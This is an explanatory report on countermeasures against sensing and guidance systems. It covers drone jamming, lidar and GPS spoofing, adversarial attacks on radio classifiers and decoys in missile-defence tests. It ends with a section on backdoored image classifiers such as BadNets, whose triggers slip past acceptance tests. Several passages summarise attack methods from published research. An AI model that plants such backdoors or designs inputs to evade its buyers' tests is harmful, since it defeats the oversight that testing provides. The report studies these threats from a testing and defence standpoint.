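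In September 2026, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* that Russian drones would soon carry 20-element antennas. Another way to counter jamming is to steer by camera instead of by satellite. One type of Russian drone may now do this, according to an unconfirmed report described in *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026).

### Foil strips over Hamburg

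The countermeasure cycle is much older than GPS. On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped metal-coated paper strips, now called chaff. The strips were about half as long as the wavelength of the main German gun-laying and fighter-control radars, so they reflected those signals strongly and filled the screens with echoes that looked like bombers. The British lost 12 of 791 aircraft, far fewer than usual for a raid on a large German city.

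The Germans recovered within months. They sent up fighter pilots to search by eye over the burning cities, and they fitted other fighters with a longer-wavelength radar that the existing strips barely affected. In March 1944 the British lost 95 of 795 bombers in a raid on Nuremberg, though moonlight and a badly chosen route also contributed. That July a German crew mistakenly landed at a British airfield in a plane carrying one of the new radars. British engineers examined the radar and cut longer strips to counter it.

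Britain had chaff ready more than a year before it used it in the raid on Hamburg, and held it back largely for fear that Germany would copy it. Germany had developed its own chaff and held it back for the same reason. Years of operational data on the German radars from before the raid would not have revealed their vulnerability to chaff. A good record in the field may only mean that the enemy is saving a countermeasure for a more important occasion.

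### Retraining and shared weaknesses

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, sees Excalibur as a case of good hardware held back by software that its owners could not adapt quickly. Online.UA quotes his estimate that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing, and that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. A learned system should be easier to adapt quickly than a shell, because its owner can retrain it and send the new version to every unit by data link, without building new antennas. In the table above, moving from yearly to monthly repairs raises the average hit rate from 14 to 47 per cent.

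That gain disappears if the enemy speeds up too, because the average depends only on the ratio of the repair interval to the half-life. Monthly retraining against a half-life of one week does no better than repairing Excalibur every nine and a half months. An enemy who needs a new tarpaulin rather than a new jammer may well adapt that fast. Retraining also cannot begin until someone has noticed the failures and collected examples of them, which was difficult even with Excalibur, whose misses left craters. Testing may take longer than training if the owner repeats the 299-trial test for every new version.

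Engineers can also calculate how many jamming directions an antenna should block after they add elements to it. A receiver that withstands a jammer of a given strength will normally withstand a weaker one in the same place. There is no comparable rule for predicting how a retrained model will handle disguises outside its new training data.

A successful attack does more damage when many weapons run the same model. Each Russian jammer covered only a limited area, so Russia had to put one wherever it wanted protection from Excalibur. A disguise that defeats a detector can work against every copy of it, anywhere on the front, once soldiers learn how to make it. Suppose ten drones search for one vehicle, and each has a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If their failures were independent, all ten would miss it once in ten billion searches. If they run the same model and there is a one in five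 chance that the enemy has found a disguise that defeats it, all ten will miss at least one time in five. Using several models would reduce this risk but not remove it, and the owner would have to retrain and test each one separately.

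## False signals to the sensors of learned systems

Jamming can throw guided shells off course and cut the radio links pilots use to steer small attack drones. Both armies in Ukraine have responded with drones that navigate or home in on a target by camera, often with learned software on board. Jamming affects these drones much less, so an enemy has more reason to deceive their sensors.

### Drones that steer by camera

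Most of Ukraine's small attack drones are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the aircraft. The main published success rates come from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025), which draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. Pilots told Bondar that ordinary FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

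In the most common arrangement, the pilot still finds the target and chooses to attack it. He flips a switch to lock on, and the software tracks the target in the video and steers the drone towards it. One Ukrainian company charges $50 to $100 for a module that does this. Russian jammers that guard valuable equipment typically cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Recognition software can lock on from about a kilometre away, so the drone no longer needs its radio link when it reaches the jammed area.

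Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed with the figure of 70 to 80 per cent, but Bondar cites no trial, and a company that sells guidance has an interest in a high figure. She concludes that success becomes three to four times as likely, though her own ranges allow 3.5 to 8 times. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the gain is only about twofold, so part of the improvement comes from replacing skill that most pilots lack. The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. If half of all drones are lost before the pilot can lock on, 75 per cent per lock is only 37.5 per cent per launch. A drone that reaches a tank or trench counts as a success even if it misses the weak spot where a hit would destroy the target.

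The figures also come from a time when the Russians had encountered few of these drones. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the drones it built that year. Excalibur shells, too, hit more than half their targets before the Russians adapted. Decoys and camouflage are the obvious ways to counter a camera. CSIS says learned recognition can spot decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys among the main things that confuse it. It reports no error rate for either case.

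In May 2025, Russian developers also announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator has picked it, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). In October 2026, a Ukrainian defence adviser warned that Russia's long-range Geran drones now navigate by comparing the ground with stored Google map images (Murdoch, 2026). Ukraine can look at the same images, which might help it guess which landmarks such a drone relies on, but changing how a landscape looks from the air takes far more work than switching on a jammer.

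Some drones avoid jamming without learned guidance by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The figure does not measure how often they hit their targets. But the cable lets a person watch the video until impact, so a decoy has to fool that person in addition to any software.

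### A lost signal and a false one

The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, shows the pilot the signal-to-noise ratio of his radio link. When a jammer drowns out the signal, the ratio falls to around zero and the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed area. He can't steer until then, but he knows about the jamming and has a fallback.

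A false signal gives no warning because it reaches the sensor through the same channel as the real ones, as *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains. Its strength may be normal or higher. A learned classifier makes this worse because it usually has to choose one of its classes whatever it receives, and it may give a strange input a high confidence score. Navigation or steering software then acts on that classification.

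A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of several signals. The signals travel at the speed of light, about 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so tiny timing errors cause large errors in the calculated position. A spoofer who sends a consistent set of mistimed signals makes the receiver calculate a wrong position even though its reception is good.

Passing a jamming test is little evidence that a system can withstand spoofing. In 2024, the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone at a Ukrainian test range while seven powerful jammers ran at once, and the drone passed. Its software estimates position from cameras, satellite signals and motion sensors together, which is a sensible way to cope with losing one of them. Spoofing instead adds a false satellite position to the estimate, which may pull the result away from the truth.

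Spoofing is harder than jamming. A jammer needs enough power on the right frequency, while a spoofer must also get the timing and content of the signal right. The best-documented experiments on how much this difficulty protects a learned system used the laser sensors of self-driving cars.

### False echoes in a car's lidar

A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. If an echo returns after time $t$, and light travels at speed $c$, the object is at a distance of

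$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

A lidar calculates distance from the time a light pulse takes to return, so an attacker who shines his own pulse into the sensor can place a false point by choosing when to fire. Firing ten nanoseconds earlier brings the point 1.5 metres closer. The lidar combines its points into a three-dimensional cloud, which a learned detector searches for cars and people.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make a detector report a car that was not there. Their target was Apollo, driving software that the Chinese company Baidu publishes openly. In indoor laser tests, they could inject about 100 false points, 60 of them reliably, within an angle of 8 degrees. A real car nearby can return a thousand points. They then used software to add false points to lidar recordings from a street in California.

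All attempts without guided search failed. The researchers inserted the false points at 100 different angles around the car and saw no false obstacle. They also tried 100 random patterns of 160 points each, more points than their laser could produce, and again saw no false obstacle. By the zero-failure rule, a tester could have claimed with 95 per cent confidence that the detector resists at least 97 per cent of such random patterns.

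Cao and colleagues then searched for a pattern by following the gradient through the detector, as attackers do with pictures. The search often got stuck, so they restarted it from many positions. This raised the average success rate from 18.9 to 43.3 per cent across attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points. With 60 points, the rate reached about 75 per cent. The detector labelled every false obstacle a vehicle. In Apollo's simulator, one false obstacle made the car brake from 43 kilometres an hour to a standstill within a second.

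So few points were enough partly because Apollo flattened the point cloud into a grid of cells seen from above, which lost much of the information about height. The software detected one false car, made from 20 injected points, as an obstacle of 283 points because it counted laser echoes from the road surface as part of the car. A person looking at the cloud from the side would probably have noticed that most of the "car" was flat on the ground.

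The 75 per cent figure rests on limited evidence. The 300 test scans all came from one 30-second drive, so by Strigini and Littlewood's advice on correlated readings they amount to very few independent trials. The attackers also had full access to the software and did not have to aim a laser at a moving car. According to *Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023), later researchers found that the same patterns did not affect two other detectors, and responded by developing a more general attack that relies on the physics of lidar and needs no access to the detector.

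### The same attack on a road

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues addressed the problem of aiming a laser at a moving lidar. They drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a person standing beside a private road, while a roadside laser device tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away. They made four drives at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 kilometres an hour.

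Their main attack hid the person instead of adding an object. The device fired pulses so rapidly that they swamped the real echoes from one part of the scene, which is closer to jamming than to spoofing. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the person while the car was under attack and driving at 60 kilometres an hour. The researchers used a stronger version of the attack against the AT128, a lidar that recognises its own echoes by checking the spacing between its pulses.

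| Distance to the person | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 metres | 6 per cent | 100 per cent | 0 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 40 to 50 metres | 11 per cent | 100 per cent | 30 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 30 to 40 metres | 0 per cent | 100 per cent | 47 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 20 to 30 metres | 0 per cent | 96 per cent | 51 per cent | 50 per cent |

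The attack on the Livox worked almost perfectly until the car was 20 metres from the person, which is the car's braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. With the AT128, the detector missed the person about half the time between 20 and 30 metres, with or without an attack, so a 50 per cent success rate at that range is no evidence that the attack had any effect.

This attack shows that jamming is not always obvious either. The lidar still delivers a full cloud of points, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the false ones as statistically indistinguishable from real returns when software examines only the cloud. Software might still detect that part of the scene has become noise, but it cannot recover the person by deleting the false points.

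Sato and colleagues also injected a false wall, which is spoofing in the strict sense. At 20 to 30 metres, the wall contained about 1,000 points on average, ten times as many as Cao's equipment could produce. But the attack worked only because the lidar was an older model that fires in a predictable order. Newer models vary their timing at random, so an attacker can't predict the next pulse and therefore can't choose where the false points appear. For now, the attack that only destroys information works on more sensors than the one that plants a false object.

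In a final trial, a small self-driving vehicle stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Under the hiding attack, it drove into an inflatable car at 5 kilometres an hour. The vehicle's software found obstacles by grouping nearby points, which needs no learned model. A false signal can cause damage before a learned model processes the data, so a more robust network would not have been enough to protect the vehicle.

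### Weak signals against radio classifiers

Armies also want software to recognise what kind of transmission a receiver has picked up, for example to tell an enemy's data link from civilian traffic. A learned classifier can do this from the signal's modulation, the way the transmitter varies a radio wave to carry data. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, found that extremely small changes to the signal considerably reduced such a classifier's accuracy. *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) describes changes that were computed on a substitute network, without access to the target, and that cut the performance of two differently built classifiers by 60 per cent.

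These attacks changed the numbers that the classifier received. A real attacker has to transmit his change through the air, where distance weakens it and delay shifts its phase, the point its wave has reached in its cycle. For a small change $\delta$ that the attacker has matched to the classifier's gradient $g$, the loss rises by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx |g|\,|h|\,|\delta|\cos\varphi$$

where $|h|$ is the fraction of the signal's amplitude that survives the journey and $\varphi$ is the phase shift he failed to allow for. At 90 degrees the change does nothing, and at 180 degrees it helps the classifier. If he knows nothing about the phase, the effect averages out to zero.

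In experiments for *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim and colleagues (2020) found that attacks worked only when their design accounted for the signal's path to the receiver. An enemy can easily measure the path to his own receiver but would have trouble measuring the path to someone else's, especially one on a moving aircraft that transmits nothing. Kim and colleagues also propose a defence with a robustness certificate based on randomised smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues developed for pictures.

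### Three sensors and one attack

Engineers often guard against a bad sensor by adding others. Suppose a vehicle carries a camera, a lidar and a radar, and each wrongly reports an obstacle 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together with probability

$$0.01^3 = 10^{-6}$$

or once in a million engagements. Now suppose an enemy finds an attack that fools all three at once in 5 per cent of engagements. The probability of joint failure becomes

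$$0.05 + 0.95\times 10^{-6} \approx 0.05$$

which is 50,000 times as high. Better sensors would hardly help. Cutting each error rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce the chance of an accidental joint failure to one in a billion, and the total would still be 5 per cent.

Many systems go by the majority, and then the attacker needs only two of the three. By chance, at least two are wrong with probability

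$$3\times 0.01^2\times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

If the enemy fools two sensors in 5 per cent of engagements, failure becomes about 170 times as likely. The ratio is smaller because the majority rule was less reliable to begin with. Cao and colleagues recommend combining sensors but say this defence works only while most of them work correctly.

A buyer is unlikely to have measured a one-in-a-million rate of joint failure among a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar. Showing it directly at 95 per cent confidence would take about three million trials without a joint failure, so testers usually measure each sensor's failure rate separately and multiply the rates. This assumes that the sensors fail independently, but fog can make sensors fail together even without an enemy, and an enemy looks for ways to make them do so. One decoy may be enough, since a dummy vehicle with the right shape,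 a heater and some metal inside gives all three sensors consistent evidence of a target.

The 5 per cent is an assumption. The true figure may be far lower for sensors that work on different physical principles, because a laser pulse that adds a point to a lidar's point cloud does not affect a radar. But even a success rate of one in 100,000 would make joint failure about eleven times as likely as by chance.

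### Checks between sensors

Multiplying error rates treats the sensors as independent, but software can also compare their readings. If a lidar shows a car five metres ahead and the camera shows empty road, one of them is wrong, and the software can raise an alarm without knowing which. It can also compare readings over time, since a real car does not materialise between one reading and the next.

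Position is easier to check than identity. A robot with a lidar often estimates its position by matching each new scan to a map or to earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) claims the first real-world attack that misled such a robot over a long journey. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made the attack work in cities and indoors, where plentiful landmarks had usually made it fail. They also built a defence that compares the position estimated from lidar with one calculated from the robot's motion sensors alone. The defence detected the attacks, including their own, and limited the resulting error.

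Every check of this kind needs a threshold, because sensor readings differ slightly even without an attack. Suppose the difference between two position readings varies normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the software compares them ten times a second. If successive comparisons were independent, an alarm set at $3\sigma$ would go off by mistake about 1.6 times a minute, and one set at $5\sigma$ about once every two days. With the $5\sigma$ threshold, an attacker who wants a 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed for a minute can shift one reading by only about $1.2\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 2 metres, this shift is less than 2.5 metres, so the check rules out any sudden large deception.

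He does better if he is patient. Motion sensors accumulate error, and a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration puts the calculated position wrong by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.01\times 60^2 = 18 \text{ metres}$$

after one minute, and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. If the software widens its threshold to match, a slow deception fits inside it. If it corrects the motion estimate regularly from satellite positions, a spoofer who moves those positions gradually will move the reference along with them. A second independent reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, would make him falsify that as well.

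Other checks use a secret instead of a second sensor. A lidar can switch off its laser at random moments and keep listening. Any echo that arrives during a pause must be false, so an attacker who cannot predict the pauses will reveal the attack. Cao and colleagues discuss this method and the related use of random pulse shapes, but warn that both complicate the sensor and reduce its performance. Neither method exposes a dummy vehicle, because it reflects real pulses at the right times.

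An attacker who knows which checks a system runs can design a false signal to pass them. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a printed umbrella designed to deceive drones that follow a person by camera. Such a drone may judge its distance by how large the person appears, so a pattern that makes him seem smaller draws it closer. The researchers designed the pattern to stay consistent from place to place and moment to moment, so that it would get past existing consistency checks. In flight tests where they had full knowledge of the tracking model, they drew the drone close enough to capture or crash it every time. They did not have to fool a second kind of sensor, so their result is weak evidence about drones that also measure distance by radar or laser.

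The owner must also decide what the weapon does after an alarm. If it breaks off its attack whenever two sensors disagree, an enemy can protect a tank with a crude false signal that sets off the check. The false signal then works something like jamming instead of deceiving the weapon, which is an improvement if the weapon has a good fallback. If the fallback is to trust the remaining sensor, the enemy will concentrate on deceiving that sensor.

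## Missile defence tests and the decoys an enemy would choose

The Pentagon has tested its main defence against intercontinental missiles since 1999, and critics have long argued that the decoys in those tests are too easy to recognise. The system, called Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), has 44 interceptor rockets in silos in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a small steerable craft that destroys an incoming nuclear warhead by colliding with it. The United States built GMD to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, not a full Russian attack.

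### Warheads and balloons in space

A North Korean missile aimed at the United States would burn its engines for a few minutes and then release its warhead, which would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains that decoys work well in this phase because there is no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon released with the warhead follows the same path. Air separates light decoys from the warhead only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes, and GMD's interceptors have to strike long before that, above the atmosphere.

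The defence therefore has to pick out the warhead by its shape, heat, motion or radar echo, and the attacker can alter all four. He can build balloons that resemble the warhead. He can also disguise the warhead, for example by hiding it in a balloon among empty ones. Or he can release many objects that all look different, so that the warhead does not stand out.

Shape helps least. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, explains that the kill vehicle's infrared sensor registers every object as a point of light until one or two seconds before impact. Even an advanced kill vehicle that could accelerate sideways at four times the force of gravity would move only

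$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 39\times 1^2 \approx 20 \text{ metres}$$

in the last second, while the objects may be hundreds of metres apart. The kill vehicle has to choose earlier, from each point's brightness at several infrared wavelengths and from how the brightness fluctuates. Its software compares these readings with predictions that engineers loaded before the launch. The predictions do the same job as the training data of a learned classifier, and they are useful only if the enemy's objects resemble the ones the engineers expected.

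### Eleven successes in twenty tests

The American Physical Society counts 20 intercept tests since 1999. The interceptor destroyed its target in 11 of them, a success rate of 55 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval from 32 to 77 per cent. The chair of the society's study still gave a total of 20 tests in seminar slides from April 2026 (Lamb 2026, *Golden Dome*).

The Pentagon counts one more success, a 2006 test in which the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow. The head of the Pentagon's test office called it "a hit, but not a kill", according to *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group and persistent critic of GMD. Counting that test as a success moves the interval to 36 to 81 per cent.

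Both intervals treat the tests as repeated trials of one system, but the system changed. The first ten tests used prototype interceptors, and the later ones carried several versions of the kill vehicle. The last four tests all succeeded, so the present system may succeed more than 55 per cent of the time. But by the zero-failure rule, four successes support a claim of only 47 per cent, and even that is too high because the count starts just after the last failure. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops GMD, cites 92 successes in 112 attempts, or 82 per cent, but that total includes systems built to stop shorter-range missiles.

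*Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021), a table prepared for the physicists' study, lists eight clear failures. Two interceptors never launched, three kill vehicles did not separate from their rockets, one had a fault in its sensor's cooling, and two had guidance faults. The table lists no test in which the kill vehicle hit a decoy by mistake, so the success rate mostly measures whether the rockets and kill vehicles work. The absence of such mistakes counts in GMD's favour, but how much depends on how hard it was to tell the target from the decoys.

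### Which decoys the tests included

In 1997 and 1998, before the first intercept test, the programme flew two sensors past a group of objects. According to Wright, who then worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, the kill vehicle could not distinguish some of the decoys from the mock warhead, and the programme left those decoys out of later tests. The table compares the infrared brightness of the objects in the early intercept tests with that of the mock warhead.

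| Object | Tests | Brightness relative to the warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon 2.2 metres across | 1999 to 2000 | About 6 times |
| Balloon 1.7 metres across | 2001 to 2002 | More than 3 times |
| Balloon 0.6 metres across | 2002 | One third to one half |
| Final stage of the target missile | 1999 to 2002 | About 3 times |

If two balloons have the same surface and temperature, their brightness is proportional to the square of their diameter. The 1.7-metre balloon should therefore be $6\times(1.7/2.2)^2$, or about 3.6 times, as bright as the warhead, which agrees with the table. A balloon of some size between the large and small ones would have matched the warhead's average brightness, but the tests used only balloons that were clearly too bright or too dim. A real decoy would also have to match the warhead at other wavelengths and in its motion.

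The engineers also gave the kill vehicle the expected appearance of each object in advance. During a test in July 2000, the decoy balloon failed to inflate properly, and Ronald Kadish, the general in charge of the programme, was filmed saying, "This presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect." The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so nobody learned whether a misshapen balloon would have confused it.

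As far as the public evidence shows, later tests were no harder in this respect. Two tests in 2006 and 2007 included no decoys, and in 2008 the balloons failed to deploy. The 2014 test included two balloons, but the Missile Defense Agency's report to Congress rated the difficulty of picking out the warhead as close to the minimum. Published video of the 2017 test appears to show one decoy, much dimmer than the warhead. Balloons certainly or probably flew in seven of the successful tests. If each counts as a trial of the kill vehicle's choice, seven correct choices support a claim that it picks the warhead at least 65 per cent of the time, and only against balloons of this kind.

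Other test conditions favoured the defence. The American Physical Society reports that testers timed every successful intercept so that the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Lewis and Grego record one night test, which ended when the kill vehicle failed to separate. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none involved several attacking missiles at once. In the 2017 test the mock warhead spun steadily, which kept its brightness constant. A North Korean warhead might well tumble and flicker. Wright notes that the programme had planned tests against a tumbling warhead for 2001 and 2002 but had not flown one by 2018.

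### What each side concludes

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reports in *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal year 2025 that GMD has demonstrated that it can defend the United States against a small number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures" if all the supporting radars and satellites are working. The physicists conclude that GMD's effectiveness in battle is likely to be low and that it will not reliably stop more than the simplest attacks within 15 years.

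These verdicts differ less than they appear to. The American Physical Society quotes an earlier version of the test office's sentence and accepts that GMD may provide some capability against one or a few missiles with simple countermeasures. The test office does not claim that GMD would work against better decoys. Even if they agreed on every test result, they could still disagree about whether the system would protect a city.

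The Missile Defense Agency answered the first edition of the physicists' study in 2022. In Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats*, its spokesman, Robert Carver, points to the two tests since 2017 against intercontinental-range targets. He says that both targets used countermeasures and that the interceptors identified and destroyed both warheads. This answers the claim that GMD has never faced a decoy, but not the physicists' complaint that the decoys looked nothing like the warhead. Carver does not say what the countermeasures were.

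The agency's better argument is that outsiders rely on old data because the current data are secret. Wright had to work out what the later decoys looked like from published videos, and he may have missed something. But the test office, DOT&E, has access to secret results and makes a similar complaint in its public report, writing that flight tests, ground tests and simulations across American missile defence have all included too little variety in realistic countermeasures. It adds that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to reproduce combat, and that enemy missiles are developing faster than the targets and computer models that represent them.

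### What an enemy can build

The dispute is therefore about which decoys North Korea could put on a missile. The American Physical Society argues that North Korea could obtain effective ones. The physics is well known, and American intelligence agencies predicted in 1999 that new missile powers would have countermeasures such as simple balloons by the time they flight-tested intercontinental missiles. The agencies also thought Russia and China would probably be willing to sell the technology. North Korea has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which could surround a warhead with debris that looks similar on radar. But it has not publicly demonstrated decoys on a long-range missile.

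CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* disputes the claim that decoys are easy, citing the history of countries that tried to build them. By 1978 the United States had spent more than $1.9 billion on its main programme, or $9.4 billion in 2024 money. Chaff took almost a decade to develop. The first set of countermeasures for the Polaris submarine missile would have failed against the Soviet defence it was meant to beat, because its chaff and jammers were made for the wrong frequencies and its decoys were too small for the Soviet radar to detect. In a 1961 Soviet trial, radar operators could tell inflatable decoys from the warhead, according to the designer of the defence. Attackers also cannot know whether the defender has changed its software since they designed their decoys.

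This history shows that a country can easily build decoys that do not work, and it should lower confidence that North Korea's would work the first time. It is weaker evidence that North Korea could not build useful ones. The American planners wanted countermeasures they could rely on in a nuclear war, while a country with a few missiles might accept a one in three chance of getting a warhead through. CSIS also points out that American-built defences in Ukraine have shot down Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures, but those intercepts take place in the atmosphere, where light balloons are useless.

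CSIS argues that an attacker needs flight tests to trust his decoys, and the United States could learn to recognise the decoys by watching those tests. The physicists accept this for balloons that imitate a warhead, but they think ground tests, which nobody would see, would be enough for a balloon that encloses the warhead.

### Why more of the same tests would not settle it

Let $h$ be the probability that an interceptor destroys the object it aims at, and $q$ the probability that the enemy's decoys match the warhead well enough to defeat the sensors. If they do, let $g$ be the probability that the defence picks the warhead anyway. Assuming that the defence always chooses correctly when the decoys do not match, one interceptor stops one warhead with probability

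$$P = h\,\big[(1-q) + q\,g\big]$$

Suppose many more tests had shown $h$ to be 90 per cent. Suppose also that nine matching balloons accompany the warhead, so a blind guess gives $g = 0.1$.

| Probability that the decoys match the warhead | Chance of stopping the warhead |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 17 per cent |

A reader might choose the first row based on CSIS's history, or the last based on the physicists' argument. Further tests with bright and dim balloons would improve the estimate of $h$ but do almost nothing to improve the estimate of $q$. Even a perfect interceptor would raise the last figure only to 19 per cent.

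Such tests are also slow and expensive. Showing 90 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence takes 29 tests without a failure. At $200 million to $300 million each, they would cost $5.8 billion to $8.7 billion, and at the past rate of 20 tests in 24 years they would take about 35 years.

Firing more interceptors helps against mechanical faults. If each has a 55 per cent chance of destroying its target and they fail independently, four fired at the same object will destroy it 96 per cent of the time. But if the defence cannot tell which object is the warhead, it has to fire at all of them. At four interceptors per object, one warhead and ten convincing decoy balloons would use up all 44 interceptors.

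### Decoys from an independent red team

In 2010, Congress ordered a study of the decoy problem from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon. According to the American Physical Society, JASON recommended giving government-sponsored laboratories and academic groups full inside knowledge of the programme so they could supply "Red Team challenges" to the system. The red team would choose the decoys, and the engineers who program the kill vehicle would not see them before the flight.

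The trials could begin with flybys rather than intercepts, as in 1997 and 1998. A sensor would fly past the objects while the software tried to identify the warhead, so a faulty thruster or a failed separation would not hide whether the software chose correctly. With ten objects in each group, a random guess would be right one time in ten, and three guesses in a row would all be right one time in a thousand. A few flights could therefore show whether the software does better than guessing, but not that it is 90 per cent reliable.

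Two teams designing decoys would reveal more about $q$ than one. The first would have full knowledge of the defence, as JASON proposed. The second would have only public information and a budget that North Korea could afford, and could not run flight tests. If the second team's decoys fooled the software, CSIS's argument that decoys need costly trials and knowledge of the defence would be much weaker. If only the first team succeeded, that argument would look stronger, and keeping the defence's methods secret would matter more. If both failed, the defence would have beaten only the decoys those two teams devised, but that would still be far better evidence than another success against a balloon six times too bright.

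DOT&E also wants the agency to explore "parametric" targets, which would let testers vary a threat's features methodically. Testers could make decoys gradually more like the warhead to find when the software starts to make mistakes. A red team might then try something that none of the adjustable features cover.

The agency has reasons to avoid such trials. It argues that tests discourage other countries from acquiring missiles by showing that the United States can shoot them down, and a publicised failure would do the opposite. If the results were published, an enemy would also learn which decoys work. Keeping the results secret would avoid both problems, but the public would then have to rely on a summary from the test office or another body with access to them.

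The hardware has changed since most of these tests. In June 2025 a new radar in Alaska, built to help separate warheads from decoys, tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile. It passed on the data, and GMD then simulated an intercept. The US Space Force accepted the radar for service that December, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. Because the intercept was simulated, the June test did not show how well the radar and kill vehicle together would handle a convincing decoy.

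Golden Dome, the much larger missile shield that President Trump has ordered, would add interceptors in orbit. These could avoid the decoy problem by striking a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any balloons. But Lamb says some people now propose using them against warheads already coasting through space, where they would face the same decoys as GMD. GMD's replacement interceptor passed a ground test of its second-stage motor in August 2026, and the agency aims to flight-test it in 2029. A red team that started now would have about three years to prepare decoys for that test.

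## Backdoored models that pass acceptance tests

The decoys, jammers and disguises described so far work against honestly built systems. An enemy who can access the training data or the model file can instead build in a failure before the buyer tests anything. A backdoored model handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a particular trigger is present, such as a sticker, a phrase or a formation of vehicles. The buyer's testers don't know the trigger, so their test inputs almost certainly won't contain it.

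### A yellow square on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack for image classifiers. In its scenario, a customer sends a network design and training pictures to an outside company, which returns a trained network. The customer then runs a sampled acceptance test, accepting the network if it is accurate enough on pictures he withheld from the company.

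Their network found American road signs in pictures and sorted them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. To plant the backdoor, they copied the stop-sign pictures and pasted a small image onto each sign, about as big as a Post-it note would be on a real one. They labelled these copies as speed-limit signs and added them to the training data.

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
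|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0 per cent | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3 per cent | 90.3 per cent |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1 per cent | 94.2 per cent |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2 per cent | 93.7 per cent |

The network with the flower backdoor did slightly better on ordinary signs than the clean network. The bomb backdoor was more noticeable, because the network containing it recognised only 76.3 per cent of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3 per cent for the clean network. But a customer who outsources the training has no clean network for comparison. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. One photograph proves little about reliability, but it shows that such a trigger can work through a camera.

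The network has enough capacity to learn the attacker's rule as well as the customer's. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in one of its late layers that responded only when the trigger was present. The extra rule hardly ever applies to ordinary pictures, so it reduces accuracy very little. The attacker also doesn't have to find a weakness in the network. Adhikari and colleagues had to compute the patch that hid aircraft from a detector that had no backdoor, but someone who controls the training can choose almost any design and train the network to respond to it.

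### The odds of meeting the trigger

Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in one image in ten million, and testers draw 10,000 images at random from the operational profile. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.001$$

or 0.1 per cent. Even then the model would probably pass. In a test of 10,000 images, it can make up to 83 errors and still demonstrate 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, so the testers would simply record one more mistake. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting the trigger at all, they would need about 30 million images, and they would have to investigate the errors instead of just counting them.

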